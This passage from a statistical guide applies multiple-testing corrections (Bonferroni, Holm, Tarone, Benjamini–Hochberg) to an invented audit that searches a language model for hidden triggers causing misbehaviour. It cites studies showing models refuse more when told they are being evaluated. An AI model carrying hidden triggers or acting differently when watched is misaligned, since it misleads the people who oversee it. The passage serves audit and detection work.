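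In their main experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question and added an instruction to answer in a certain role. They expected four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, to leave the answers largely unchanged, and four others, such as comedian and child, to alter them. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed no significant change for any medical role, but changed significantly in five of the eight tests of the other roles. The pattern was much less clear in the smaller models. Gemma-2-9B changed significantly for three of the medical roles and none of the others, which the researchers take as a sign that smaller models are less robust. Across all nine models, 18 of 72 tests were significant at the 5% level, compared with 3.6 expected by chance, but the significance marks are not corrected for the number of tests.

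The results also depend on the embedding model and the distance measure. With the researchers' usual embedding model, none of the eight medical roles changed the answers significantly, but with each of three other models, all eight did. In one comparison, only two roles had a significant effect when measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, but all eight did when measured by energy distance. Rauba and colleagues rightly emphasise that the roles with the largest effects stay much the same, but an auditor who reports triggers by their p-values would get quite different lists. The embedding model and distance measure are therefore also choices to settle before the audit.

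The researchers point out that a non-significant result means only that the chosen measure did not detect a change in meaning. In a trigger audit, a significant result does not necessarily indicate misbehaviour. For example, a condition that mentions Tibet may change what a model writes in its code comments without making the code less secure. If the auditor is looking for misbehaviour, it is better to score each output for it and use the difference in average scores as the test statistic in the permutation test.

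The p-value formula adds 1 to both counts because the original arrangement is itself one of the possible arrangements. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that including it makes the test exact under suitable conditions on how the shuffles are drawn. With B shuffles, the p-value therefore cannot be lower than 1/(B + 1), which is 0.01 for 99 shuffles and 0.001 for 999. A correction for 200 candidates may require a cut-off of 0.00025, which needs at least 3,999 shuffles.

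Some software leaves out the added 1 and reports r/B, which can be exactly zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) states that this often raises the false positive rate, and describes the problem as most serious when the zeros go into a correction for multiple comparisons. In an audit with 99 shuffles per candidate, a harmless candidate has about a 1% chance of beating every shuffle. Among 196 harmless candidates, about two would get a p-value of zero and pass any cut-off.

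More shuffles can't make up for too few outputs. Ten outputs can be divided into two arms of five in only 252 ways, so as the number of shuffles grows, the p-value approaches a value no lower than 1/252, or about 0.0040. Fisher's test has the same minimum with five outputs per arm.

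## Bonferroni correction when each cell is small

The most direct way to limit false triggers is to require a smaller p-value from every test. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the nominal level, α, by the number of candidates in the family, m. In the invented audit, with 200 candidates and an overall level of 5%, each test needs a p-value of at most 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The chance of reporting any false triggers is then at most 5%. But tests with ten outputs per arm rarely produce a p-value that small, so the audit will miss nearly all its real triggers unless the auditor changes the method or the design.

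### Why dividing by m works

Suppose m₀ of the m candidates are harmless. Each has at most an α/m chance of getting a p-value at or below α/m. The chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. Therefore

P(V ≥ 1) ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α

where V is the number of false triggers reported. With 196 harmless candidates, the sum is 196 × 0.00025 = 0.049.

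The proof doesn't assume that the tests are independent. If they are, and each has a false-positive rate equal to the cut-off, the family-wise error rate is 4.8%, which is close to the bound. If all 196 harmless candidates were rewordings of one phrase that always passed or failed together, the rate would be only 0.025%. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) uses the correction to avoid assuming that its nine groups of judgements per model are independent, and tests each group at 0.05/9 = 0.0056.

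The same sum limits the expected number of false triggers, E(V), to at most m₀ × α/m, because each harmless candidate adds its own chance of passing to the average. Gordon, Glazko and colleagues (2007) point out in *Control of the Mean Number of False Discoveries* that users of the method usually overlook this second guarantee. Under this guarantee, α can be greater than 1. An auditor who can accept an average of two false triggers per audit would set α = 2 and test each of the 200 candidates at 0.01.

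### Too few outputs to pass

A cell is the set of outputs for one candidate in one arm. With seven outputs per cell, no result can pass Fisher's test at 0.00025, because even 7 of 7 against 0 of 7 gives a p-value of 1/3,432 = 0.00029. With ten outputs per cell and no misbehaviour in the control arm, at least 9 of the 10 outputs with the condition must show misbehaviour, since 8 against 0 gives 0.00036. A trigger that causes misbehaviour 60% of the time rarely produces that many.

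| Outputs per cell (n) | Fewest misbehaving outputs that pass against a clean control arm | Power against a real trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | none pass | 0% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.9% |
| 15 | 10 | 17% |
| 20 | 10 | 37% |
| 30 | 11 | 71% |

Without correction, Fisher's test at n = 10 detects 66% of real triggers. Bonferroni correction reduces this to about 2%, and it is much stricter than the auditor required. If the normal rate of misbehaviour is 10%, the chance of flagging any of the 196 harmless candidates is less than one in a million, whereas the auditor was willing to accept 5%.

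Boschloo's test uses more of the allowance. At n = 10 it also counts 8 against 0, 9 against 1 and 10 against 2 as significant, which raises the power to 7.7%. It can reach significance with only seven outputs per cell, where 7 against 0 has a p-value of 0.00006. But with ten outputs per cell, an auditor using it would still miss more than nine in ten real triggers.

A null result from such an audit is therefore weak evidence that the model has no triggers. With ten outputs per cell, Fisher's test would find nothing in practically every audit of a model with no triggers, but also in 93% of audits of a model with four. With 30 outputs per cell, an audit would miss all four only 0.7% of the time, so a null result would be good evidence against four triggers of this strength. It would be weak evidence against weaker triggers, because the same audit has only a 3% chance of detecting one that raises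 the rate from 10% to 30%. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a result which isn't significant after correction does not establish equivalence. An auditor who reports "no triggers found" should also report how strong a trigger would have to be for the audit to find it.

### Holm's method

Holm's method relaxes the cut-off after each p-value that passes. The auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m. If it passes, the auditor compares the next smallest with α/(m − 1), then the next with α/(m − 2), and stops at the first p-value that fails.

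The method keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α, again without assuming independence. When it first rejects a harmless candidate, it has so far rejected only real triggers, so all m₀ harmless candidates are still on the list and the cut-off is at most α/m₀. A false trigger therefore requires at least one of the m₀ harmless candidates to have a p-value at or below α/m₀. Adding their probabilities as before shows that the chance of this is at most α.

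Holm's method never rejects fewer candidates than Bonferroni, but it gains little when real triggers are rare. In the invented audit, rejecting all four raises the cut-off only from 0.00025 to 0.000255. With ten outputs per cell, the next possible p-value is 0.00036, so the auditor would have to reject 61 candidates before Holm's method could reject any that Bonferroni does not. Both methods start with the same cut-off, so Holm's method can't reject any candidates unless Bonferroni rejects at least one.

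Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, used Holm's method in a study much like a trigger audit. They asked whether language models refuse more requests when the prompt includes a note saying that they are being tested. They gave four models 199 harmful and 200 benign requests in English and five Indic languages (Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada), and compared five versions of the prompt. For each comparison, they ran a separate McNemar test on every combination of model and language, 24 tests in all.

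The study treated each set of 24 tests as a separate family. The main comparison was between requests with a note announcing a formal safety evaluation and requests without one. With the note, refusals of harmful requests rose in all 24 combinations, by 13.8 percentage points on average, and 23 of the increases were significant after Holm's correction. The exception was Gemma-3-27B in Telugu, which already refused 91.5% of harmful requests without the note. Benign requests formed a separate family, in which only 3 of 24 changes were significant.

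In a subtler comparison, both notes told the model that its responses were being logged, but one said the purpose was product improvement and the other mentioned review by a safety team. Eleven of the 24 differences were significant before correction and four after. These are the five smallest p-values from two-sided McNemar tests on the counts that Garg and colleagues report, leaving out one that ties with the fifth.

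| Model and language | Requests refused only with the safety note | Requests refused only with the product note | p-value | Holm's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Telugu | 25 | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Kannada | 26 | 6 | 0.0005 | 0.0022 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Telugu | 18 | 3 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 |
| Sarvam-M, Tamil | 18 | 3 | 0.0015 | 0.0024 |
| Qwen3-32B, Bengali | 18 | 4 | 0.0043 | 0.0025 |

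The fifth p-value fails, so Holm's method stops there. Plain Bonferroni, with a cut-off of 0.0021 for every test, would have kept the same four combinations. Refusals rose in all 24, by an average of 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 5.7), so the other 20 results are not evidence that the safety note has no effect. The correction limits what the researchers can claim about a particular model in a particular language, but it does not affect the average.

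Which results survive correction can depend on how the tests are grouped into families. If Garg and colleagues had put the 72 McNemar tests from these three comparisons into one family, only two of the four results in the table would have survived. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a benchmark for sycophancy, reports Holm's correction for three different families. One result fails when every contrast in the paper is in a single family, but passes in a narrower family of primary tests, where its p-value of 0.0059 is below the cut-off of 0.0167. The paper adopts the narrower family because it matches the paper's claims.

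### Leaving out tests that cannot succeed

Tarone's method relies on the fact that small cells have few possible p-values. At n = 10, a candidate with five misbehaving outputs across both arms can't get a p-value below 0.016, however those outputs are split between the arms. At any stricter cut-off, this candidate can't be falsely flagged as a trigger, so m need not include it. As *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014) explains, such untestable hypotheses add nothing to the family-wise error rate.

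The cut-off determines which tests to leave out, but it also depends on how many tests remain. Tarone resolved this by trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each k, the auditor counts the candidates whose smallest possible p-value is at or below α/k, and stops at the first k for which the count is no more than k. The cut-off for every test is then α/k. At most k candidates can reach it, and each has a chance of at most α/k of being a false positive, so these chances again add up to at most α.

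Suppose a fairly typical run of the invented audit with ten outputs per cell produces 30 candidates with at least four misbehaving outputs in total, 12 with at least five and 5 with at least six.

| k | Cut-off (0.05/k) | Total needed to reach it | Candidates that could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 4 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 5 | 12 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 6 | 5 |

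The search stops at k = 5, giving a cut-off of 0.01, 40 times Bonferroni's. Results such as 6 against 0 and 7 against 1 now pass. The cut-off varies from audit to audit, but average power rises from 1.9% to about 34%. With 20 outputs per cell, average power rises from 37% to about two thirds.

Tarone's method selects candidates using only their totals. This differs from the mistake of glancing through the outputs for all 200 candidates and then correcting only for the most promising, because a harmless candidate's total gives no information about how its misbehaving outputs divide between the arms. *Identifying Higher-order Combinations of Binary Features* (2014) makes this argument for Fisher's test. The test's smallest possible p-value depends only on the totals, so selecting on it leaves the test's behaviour under the null hypothesis unchanged.

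That paper and the one on subgraphs apply the method to searches over combinations of features, where m grows very quickly. Twenty features have more than a million combinations. But in a fixed collection of outputs, most combinations occur too rarely to reach significance, so Tarone's method leaves them out.

Under Tarone's method, a candidate rejected at one overall level may not be rejected at a higher one. A later modification fixes this flaw. Tarone's method also treats every remaining test as if it used its full allowance of α/k, though most tests on small counts use less.

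Zhu and Guo's modified Bonferroni procedure for discrete data corrects this. For any proposed cut-off, the auditor calculates each candidate's actual chance of reaching it, given its total and assuming the candidate is harmless, and adds up these chances over the whole family. The procedure uses the largest cut-off for which the sum is at most α. Zhu and Guo prove that it controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence between the tests, provided the chances are correct, and that it rejects every hypothesis Tarone's method rejects. In the example above, the cut-off could rise to just under 0.016, because at 0.016 the seven candidates with a total of five would become eligible and add 7 × 0.016 = 0.11 to the sum.

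| Correction at n = 10 | Typical cut-off | Power against a real trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.00025 | 1.9% |
| Tarone | 0.01 | about 34% |
| Modified Bonferroni | just under 0.016 | about 40% |
| None | 0.05 | 66% |

Zhu and Guo also found large gains in simulations with small samples. In one simulation, 3 of 15 outcomes had a real difference, with rates of 10% in one group and 20% in the other. With 25 people per group, the chance of detecting at least one of the three was 3% with Bonferroni, 8% with Tarone's method and 12% with the modified Bonferroni. With 150 per group, the figures were 72%, 72% and 79%. They found that the advantage becomes minimal with more than about 50 observations per group for each hypothesis. The invented audit, with ten outputs per arm and 200 hypotheses, is far below that threshold.

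They also applied the methods to a clinical safety example with nine kinds of skin reaction in two groups of 600 and 650 patients. The smallest p-values were 0.0098 and 0.017. Bonferroni flagged neither reaction, Tarone's method flagged the first, and the modified procedure flagged both. Several of the other reactions were so rare that they could not have produced a p-value as small as 0.0098, but plain Bonferroni still counted them among the nine tests, which made its threshold stricter.

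### Shuffling for the smallest p-value

None of these methods adjusts for overlap between candidates. A family of 100 pairs of near-identical phrases has about 100 separate chances of a false alarm, but Bonferroni still divides the significance threshold by 200. Westfall and Young's minP method accounts for this overlap by estimating how small the smallest p-value in the family would be by chance.

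The permutation method is easiest to apply when the auditor has one collection of outputs and checks them for 200 features. The auditor shuffles the verdicts (misbehaved or not) among the outputs, recalculates all 200 p-values and records the smallest. Doing this 999 times and including the original arrangement gives 1,000 smallest p-values. A feature's corrected p-value is the fraction of these that are at or below its own p-value. Each output keeps its features during the shuffle, so "Tibet" and "Tibetan" overlap as much in the shuffled data as in the real data. *Optimal exact tests for multiple binary endpoints* (2016) notes that the method also works for discrete tests. If a feature can't reach a small p-value in the real data, it can't reach one in the shuffled data either.

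The method doesn't need thousands of shuffles to reach 0.00025, because the auditor compares the corrected p-value with 0.05. Fisher's formula gives the individual p-values. The auditor records the smallest p-value from each shuffle and needs only enough shuffles to find the lowest 5% of them.

*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) proves that, as the number of tests grows, the method's cut-off approaches the best one available to someone who knew how the tests depend on each other. The guarantee requires subset pivotality, which means that the p-values of the harmless candidates must vary together in the same way whether or not other candidates are real triggers. Shuffling can violate this when many arms share a control, because it moves misbehaving outputs from the real triggers' arms into the harmless ones. The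 effect should be small with four triggers among 200 candidates, but it might not be with 100 triggers.

When every candidate has its own two arms and the outputs are independent, the minP method has no overlap to exploit, so it gives nearly the same cut-off as the modified Bonferroni correction, which needs no shuffling.

### One large control arm

The hypothetical audit uses 200 separate control arms to measure the same normal rate of misbehaviour. If the audit tests every candidate trigger on the same underlying prompts, a single control arm can replace all 200, and it can be much larger than each of them.

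With 70 control outputs, very small p-values are possible even with five outputs per candidate. If all 5 outputs with the condition misbehave and none of the 70 control outputs do, Fisher's p-value is 1/C(75, 5), or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. With only five control outputs, it could not fall below 0.004. At a normal misbehavior rate of 10%, about seven of the 70 control outputs would likely misbehave, but 5 of 5 against 7 of 70 still gives 0.00005, which passes the Bonferroni threshold. Detection is now limited by having only five outputs with the condition. A result of 4 of 5 against 7 of 70 gives 0.0013, which fails, and a real trigger produces 5 of 5 only 8% of the time.

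The auditor therefore has to divide the outputs sensibly between the control arm and the candidates. If outputs in all arms vary equally, the uncertainty of each comparison is proportional to 1/n₀ + 1/n, where n₀ is the size of the control arm and n is the number of outputs per candidate. For a fixed total of n₀ + mn outputs, the best choice is

n₀ = √m × n

so the control arm should be √m times as large as each candidate's arm. The rule goes back to Charles Dunnett's work on comparing several treatments with one control, though *Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials* (2018) says that Dunnett only illustrated how inefficient equal arms are, and derives the formula itself. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) gives the example of four treatments, where the control should receive a third of the sample and each treatment a sixth.

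For 200 candidates, √m is about 14. An auditor could collect 18 outputs for each candidate and 255 shared control outputs. The total is 3,855, slightly fewer than the 4,000 needed for 200 pairs of ten-output arms. With plain Bonferroni and Fisher's test, this design has about 88% power, compared with 2% for the separate arms. No change of correction method raises power nearly as much. The formula is designed for precise estimates, not for the power of an exact test, so an auditor should also calculate the power of a few nearby designs.

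Comparisons that share a control arm also share its errors. *Dunnett's and Tukey's procedures under mixed model covariance structures* (2026) gives the covariance between any two comparisons as σ²/n₀, where σ² is the variance of a single observation and n₀ is the number of observations in the control arm. If the control arm happens to contain unusually little misbehaviour, every candidate looks worse than it should.

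The effect is easiest to see with a small control arm and no correction. Suppose all 196 harmless candidates in the invented audit share one control arm of ten outputs, and the auditor uses Fisher's test at the 5% level. The control arm will be clean in 35% of audits, and those audits will have about 2.5 false triggers on average, while the others will almost never have any.

| 196 harmless candidates, n = 10, uncorrected | Separate control arms | One shared control arm |
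|---|---|---|
| Expected false triggers | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of at least one | 59% | 33% |
| Chance of two or more | 22% | 25% |

*The use of complex clinical trials*, a review of regulators' positions, describes the same pattern in medicine, where sharing a control group between comparisons lowers the chance of at least one false positive, raises the chance of several, and leaves the expected number unchanged. A larger control group reduces the correlation between two comparisons, from 0.5 when all groups are the same size to about 0.07 when each trigger has 18 outputs and the control has 255.

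Bonferroni's guarantee still holds here because it doesn't require the tests to be independent. Tarone's method and the modified Bonferroni need more care because the argument for selecting on totals no longer holds exactly. Every candidate's total now includes the same misbehaving control outputs, so the other candidates' totals give some information about how one candidate's total divides between the arms.

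Molloy, White and colleagues (2022) argue in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group* that trials of distinct treatments should not have to adjust for multiple comparisons merely because they share a control, since separate trials of the same treatments would not have to. This is persuasive for two unrelated drugs, which a doctor would judge separately. It is much less persuasive for 200 phrases that an auditor searches hoping to find a trigger.

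### Is Bonferroni too strict?

Critics usually complain that Bonferroni is too conservative, which Gordon and colleagues blame on the conventional choice of α. They simulated 1,255 genes, 125 of which truly differed between groups, and loosened Bonferroni until its actual error rate matched that of a popular method for controlling the false discovery rate. The two methods then found the same number of real differences on average, and Bonferroni's results varied less between simulations. In the invented audit with n = 10, allowing two false triggers on average raises the cut-off to 0.01 and the power to 38%. Because the counts are so small, the expected number of false triggers would still be only about 0.01 at a normal rate of 10%.

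Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, defends Bonferroni correction for online experiments, in which companies such as Spotify, his employer, test changes to their products. One of his arguments is that it gives confidence intervals that are valid for all comparisons at once, with each interval calculated at level 1 − α/m. Holm's method has no equally simple counterpart, and its usual intervals give no informative limit for the results it declares significant. Bonferroni intervals would be useful in an audit because they show how little a null result rules out. If a candidate produces no misbehaviour in ten outputs, the corrected one-sided upper limit for its misbehaviour rate is 56%, and if it produces none in 30, the limit is 24%.

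He also points out that planning is easy with Bonferroni, because the auditor needs only α/m and the assumed rates to calculate the power for any number of outputs before collecting them. The power of Tarone's method also depends on how many candidates will have high totals, which the auditor has to guess.

He also argues that m should exclude guardrail metrics. An online experiment leads to a launch only if at least one success metric improves and no guardrail metric gets worse. A guardrail can only block a launch, so it can't add to the false launches. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, the right divisor is therefore 2, not 12. Likewise, suppose an auditor reports a candidate only if it passes Fisher's test and a human reader confirms that the outputs are harmful. m remains 200 because the reader's check can remove false triggers but not create them.

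Schultzberg finds that how much power Bonferroni loses depends on how many effects are real. He simulated eight metrics and compared Bonferroni with Hommel's method, a more powerful relative of Holm's. With one real effect, Hommel's method was at most 0.1 percentage points more likely to detect it. With eight real effects on highly correlated metrics, the gap was 10 points. In data from 1,296 Spotify experiments, counting only the success metrics, Holm's method would have led to a launch in 27.7% of comparisons and Bonferroni in 23.1%.

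The result for a single real effect fits a trigger audit well, since four triggers among 200 is an even lower proportion. It supports the conclusion that Holm's method and its relatives help little here. But Schultzberg's simulations use 1,000 observations and continuous measurements, so they leave out the main source of loss in the invented audit, which is the small number of possible p-values. He doesn't consider Tarone's method or the modified Bonferroni, which address that loss directly.

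He also concedes that Bonferroni becomes restrictive with eight or more success metrics, and recommends choosing fewer. An auditor can follow this advice only if they have good reason to drop candidates before seeing any outputs. Cutting the list from 200 candidates to 20 would raise the cut-off to 0.0025 but still give only 15% power at n = 10, and the real triggers might be among the 180 dropped.

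Plain Bonferroni is therefore too strict for 200 pairs of arms with ten outputs each, but much of the problem comes from the design. With a large shared control arm, plain Bonferroni works well and is the simplest choice. If the candidates need separate controls, for example because each requires its own prompts, the modified Bonferroni is clearly better.

Whether to control the family-wise error rate depends on how much harm a false trigger would do. Schultzberg favours controlling it because a false positive at Spotify leads a team to launch a feature that does nothing. An auditor who accuses a developer of hiding a trigger in its model is in a similar position. But if the auditor will only collect more outputs for the candidates on the list, one false trigger among several real ones does little harm, and the audit fails if it misses the real ones.

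## Controlling the share of false triggers instead: Benjamini–Hochberg

An auditor who only needs a shortlist for further testing can limit the false discovery rate instead of the family-wise error rate. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false triggers on the list. Benjamini and Hochberg introduced the standard method for limiting it.

The auditor chooses a limit q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and compares the k-th smallest with a threshold of kq/m. The auditor then finds the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold and reports the candidates with the k smallest p-values, including any that missed their own thresholds.

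Suppose the model in the invented audit misbehaves in 8 of 10 outputs with one candidate trigger, in 7 of 10 with each of three others, and in 0 of 10 in each of their control arms. No other candidate has a small p-value. With q = 0.10, the thresholds rise in steps of 0.10/200 = 0.0005.

| Rank (k) | Result | p-value | Threshold (kq/m) | At or below threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 against 0 | 0.00036 | 0.0005 | Yes |
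| 2 | 7 against 0 | 0.00155 | 0.0010 | No |
| 3 | 7 against 0 | 0.00155 | 0.0015 | No |
| 4 | 7 against 0 | 0.00155 | 0.0020 | Yes |

The fourth p-value passes, so the auditor reports all four candidates. Bonferroni at 5% has a cut-off of 0.00025 and would report none. Part of this difference comes from choosing 10% instead of 5%, because Bonferroni at 10% would report the candidate with 8 of 10, and Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 0.05 would report none.

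Whether the auditor reports a candidate depends on the results for the other candidates. If the model had misbehaved 6 times instead of 7 with one of the three candidates at 7 of 10, that candidate's p-value would be 0.0054, and the auditor would report only the candidate with 8 of 10. The auditor would drop the other two even though the evidence about them had not changed.

### Why the procedure works

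With a cut-off of t, an audit of m candidates produces at most mt false triggers on average. Dividing mt by the number reported gives a cautious estimate of the false share. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure picks the longest list for which this estimate is at most q. In the example, the estimate is 200 × 0.00155 = 0.31 false triggers among four reports, or 7.7%.

That is an estimate from one set of results, so it doesn't prove that the average share stays below q. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, give a short proof for independent tests. Take one harmless candidate and hold all the other p-values fixed. Those other p-values determine how long the list will be if this candidate is on it. Call that length k. The candidate gets onto the list only if its own p-value is at most kq/m, which has a probability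 of at most kq/m. If it does, it adds 1/k to the false share. On average it therefore adds at most

kq/m × 1/k = q/m

The length of the list cancels out, and adding up the contributions of the m₀ harmless candidates gives a false discovery rate of at most m₀q/m. With 196 harmless candidates out of 200 and q = 0.10, this bound is 9.8%.

### Little gain when triggers are rare

A lone trigger has to meet the first threshold, q/m, which is Bonferroni's cut-off at level q. Benjamini–Hochberg is more lenient than Bonferroni only when several candidates have small p-values.

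Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations show how much the gain depends on this. When all 32 hypotheses were real effects of varying strength, Bonferroni detected 42% of them and the new procedure detected 65%. When two of four hypotheses were real effects, the two methods detected 62% and 70%. But real effects made up at least a quarter of the hypotheses in every configuration they simulated, compared with 2% in the invented audit.

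With ten outputs per cell and four real triggers, Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 0.10 detects 6.5% of them, and Bonferroni at 10% detects 6.2%. The example above is a very lucky audit, because all four real triggers get p-values of 0.002 or less in only about one audit in 1,800. If 100 of the 200 candidates were real triggers, Benjamini–Hochberg would detect about half of them, while Bonferroni would still detect 6.2%.

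Benjamini–Hochberg also adds little power under a better design. With 18 outputs per candidate and a shared control arm of 255, Bonferroni at 5% has about 88% power and Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 0.05 has a little over 90%.

### Small cells and discrete versions

The bound of q/m per harmless candidate is loose when cells are small, because Fisher's test then rejects far less often than its nominal level allows. In the invented audit with n = 10, the actual false discovery rate is below 0.01%, although the auditor was willing to accept 10%.

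Discrete versions of the procedure tighten the bound in the same way as the modified Bonferroni. They use F(t), the chance that a harmless candidate with a given total gets a p-value of t or less. Plain Benjamini–Hochberg requires mt ≤ kq, where t is the k-th smallest p-value. Heyse's 2011 version replaces mt with the sum of F(t) over all candidates.

In the example, mt is 0.31 at the fourth p-value. But a candidate needs at least seven misbehaving outputs in total to get a p-value as low as 0.00155. If only the four reported candidates have that many, the sum is 3 × 0.00155 + 0.00036 = 0.005. The limit is 4 × 0.10 = 0.4, so the auditor could report all four even at q = 0.01. In a typical run, this approach raises the power from 6.5% to roughly 50%, because results such as 5 against 0 can pass.

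Heyse's version does not always keep the false discovery rate below q. Döhler, Durand and Roquain (2017), in *Improving the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure for Discrete Tests*, correct this by dividing each F(t) by a number slightly below 1. The simpler of their two main versions divides by 1 − F(t), starts from the smallest p-value and stops at the first failure. They prove that the corrected versions control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent. The R package *DiscreteFDR* (2019) implements them.

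They tried the methods on a British database of adverse drug reactions, using one-sided Fisher tests to check 2,446 drugs for an association with amnesia. At the 5% level, plain Benjamini–Hochberg flagged 24 drugs and the discrete versions flagged 27. The discrete thresholds were about three times as high, but the gain was small because few drugs had p-values between the old and new thresholds. In simulations with 25 people per group, the discrete versions were considerably more powerful when the two groups' rates were 10% and 40%. None of the methods had useful power when the higher rate was 25% or less.

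The gain also depends on cell size. In simulations from *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests* (2011), it shrank as the samples grew and was gone at a sample size of 200.

Döhler and colleagues also prove that Heyse's version gains nothing when every test has the same distribution of p-values under its null hypothesis. Fisher's test avoids this problem in a trigger audit because the distribution of its p-values depends on the totals, which vary between candidates. Boschloo's test doesn't condition on the totals, so with equal cells its p-values have the same worst-case distribution for every candidate. An auditor who plans to use a discrete version should therefore choose Fisher's test, even though Boschloo's is more powerful for a single candidate.

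### Candidates that share data

The proof above holds the other p-values fixed, which is valid only if they carry no information about the candidate in question. Benjamini and Yekutieli prove that the procedure also works under a form of positive dependence. The condition is that learning that a harmless candidate's result is more extreme never lowers the probability that the results as a whole are high. This must hold for every definition of "high" under which raising a result never stops the results from counting as high.

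A shared control arm meets this condition. Benjamini and Yekutieli show that it holds when one hidden quantity pushes all the results in the same direction and the results are otherwise independent. Here the hidden quantity is the number of misbehaving control outputs. When that number is low, every candidate looks more suspicious, and once it is fixed, each candidate's result depends only on its own outputs. The auditor can therefore use plain Benjamini–Hochberg with a shared control arm and one-sided tests. The discrete versions have no such proof. Döhler and colleagues expect them to work under realistic dependence but consider a proof difficult.

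Other designs can produce negative dependence. Suppose an auditor has one fixed collection of outputs in many languages and compares each language with the rest. If chance puts many of the misbehaving outputs in Hindi, fewer are left for the other languages, so a high result for Hindi goes with lower results elsewhere.

For such cases, Benjamini and Yekutieli give a correction that works under any dependence. It replaces q with

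q / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

For 200 candidates the sum is about 5.88, so a limit of 10% becomes 1.7%. The first threshold falls from 0.0005 to 0.000085 and the fourth from 0.0020 to 0.00034, so the auditor in the example would report nothing.

This is a serious drawback when triggers are rare. Bonferroni also limits the false discovery rate under any dependence between tests, and at the same nominal level, the Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold is stricter than Bonferroni's until the list has six entries. Bonferroni is therefore the better choice for an auditor who expects only a few triggers.

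Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the dependence that would make their full correction necessary as bizarre and rare in practice. They report that without the correction, the error rate for two negatively correlated normal test statistics exceeds its nominal level only very slightly. A discrete version of the correction can recover much of the lost power. In the simulations of *A discrete modification of the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure* (2016), it outperformed ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg when a small or intermediate proportion of the hypotheses had strong effects.

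### An average over audits

Because q limits only the average over audits, the false share in any one audit can be much higher. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* gives an extreme example in which all the null hypotheses are true and equivalent, so all the p-values are identical. In a trigger audit, this would be like testing 200 rewordings of one harmless phrase that all gave the same result. With an ideal test and q = 0.10, 90% of audits would report nothing and the other 10% would report 200 false triggers, so the false share would average 10%, which is equal to q.

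If the tests are ideal, an auditor who runs Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 0.10 on 50 models without triggers can expect about five non-empty lists, even when the candidates are independent. Every entry on those lists will be false, so no procedure can limit the false share when only non-empty lists are counted.

Benjamini–Hochberg does not guarantee that a fraction q of the results in a particular list are false, although q is easy to read that way. Lazic (2021), in *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives*, writes that if 200 results are significant at a false discovery rate of 5%, then 10 are false and 190 are true. Those numbers would be only a reasonable guess, even for a long list of independent results.

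An auditor who wants more assurance about the current list can limit the probability that more than a set share of its triggers, such as 10%, are false. *Controlling false discovery exceedance for heterogeneous tests* (2019) develops procedures for this, including versions for Fisher's test. These procedures offer little for a short list. If the list has fewer than ten entries, a single false trigger puts the share above 10%, so the requirement amounts to having no false triggers.

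### Easy triggers can let in doubtful ones

The average is also taken over all the entries in a list, and the candidates nearest the cut-off are the most likely to be false. An auditor can exploit this, perhaps unintentionally, by adding candidates that are certain to pass.

Suppose the auditor adds 11 well-known jailbreaks (prompts that reliably make the model misbehave) to the 200 candidates, and all 11 pass easily. The next candidate on the list has a threshold of 12 × 0.10/211 = 0.0057. In the original family, its threshold would have been 0.0005 if it had been the only one to pass. A candidate with a result of 6 against 0, which has a p-value of 0.0054, now counts as a trigger, although the jailbreaks provide no evidence about it.

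Adding known jailbreaks to the candidates can greatly increase the number of false triggers. Suppose all 200 original candidates are harmless, the tests are ideal, and the auditor adds 40 known jailbreaks. The list will contain the 40 jailbreaks and an average of about 3.7 false triggers. The false discovery rate is 8.3%, within the 10% limit, but every trigger on the list that the auditor didn't already know about is false.

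Benjamini and Hochberg's worked example has a mild form of this problem. In the heart attack trial, one of the 15 outcomes was death in hospital, with a p-value of 0.0095. Bonferroni at 5% rejects three hypotheses, about allergic reactions and bleeding. Their procedure also accepts the reduction in deaths as a finding, because its p-value is below the fourth threshold, 0.0133. If the trial had not measured those three other outcomes, the threshold would have been 0.05/12 = 0.0042, and the same p-value would have failed. Benjamini and Hochberg say that their procedure supports the claim about mortality "with appropriate confidence", but that confidence depends partly on the results for allergies and bleeding.

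To avoid this, the auditor should keep known triggers out of the family and test them separately. They are still useful for checking that the audit can detect misbehaviour.

Splitting a family of tests into groups is less of a problem for the false discovery rate than for the family-wise error rate when many effects are real. Benjamini and Yekutieli reanalysed a 1979 study of children's exposure to low levels of lead, which had 35 outcomes in three groups. Critics had objected that the study corrected within each group instead of across all 35. Controlling the family-wise error rate gives six significant outcomes when each group is corrected separately and two when all 35 are corrected together. Benjamini–Hochberg gives nine either way. In a trigger audit with four real triggers among 200 candidates, few effects are real, so the results may depend more on how the tests are grouped.

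### An accusation or a shortlist

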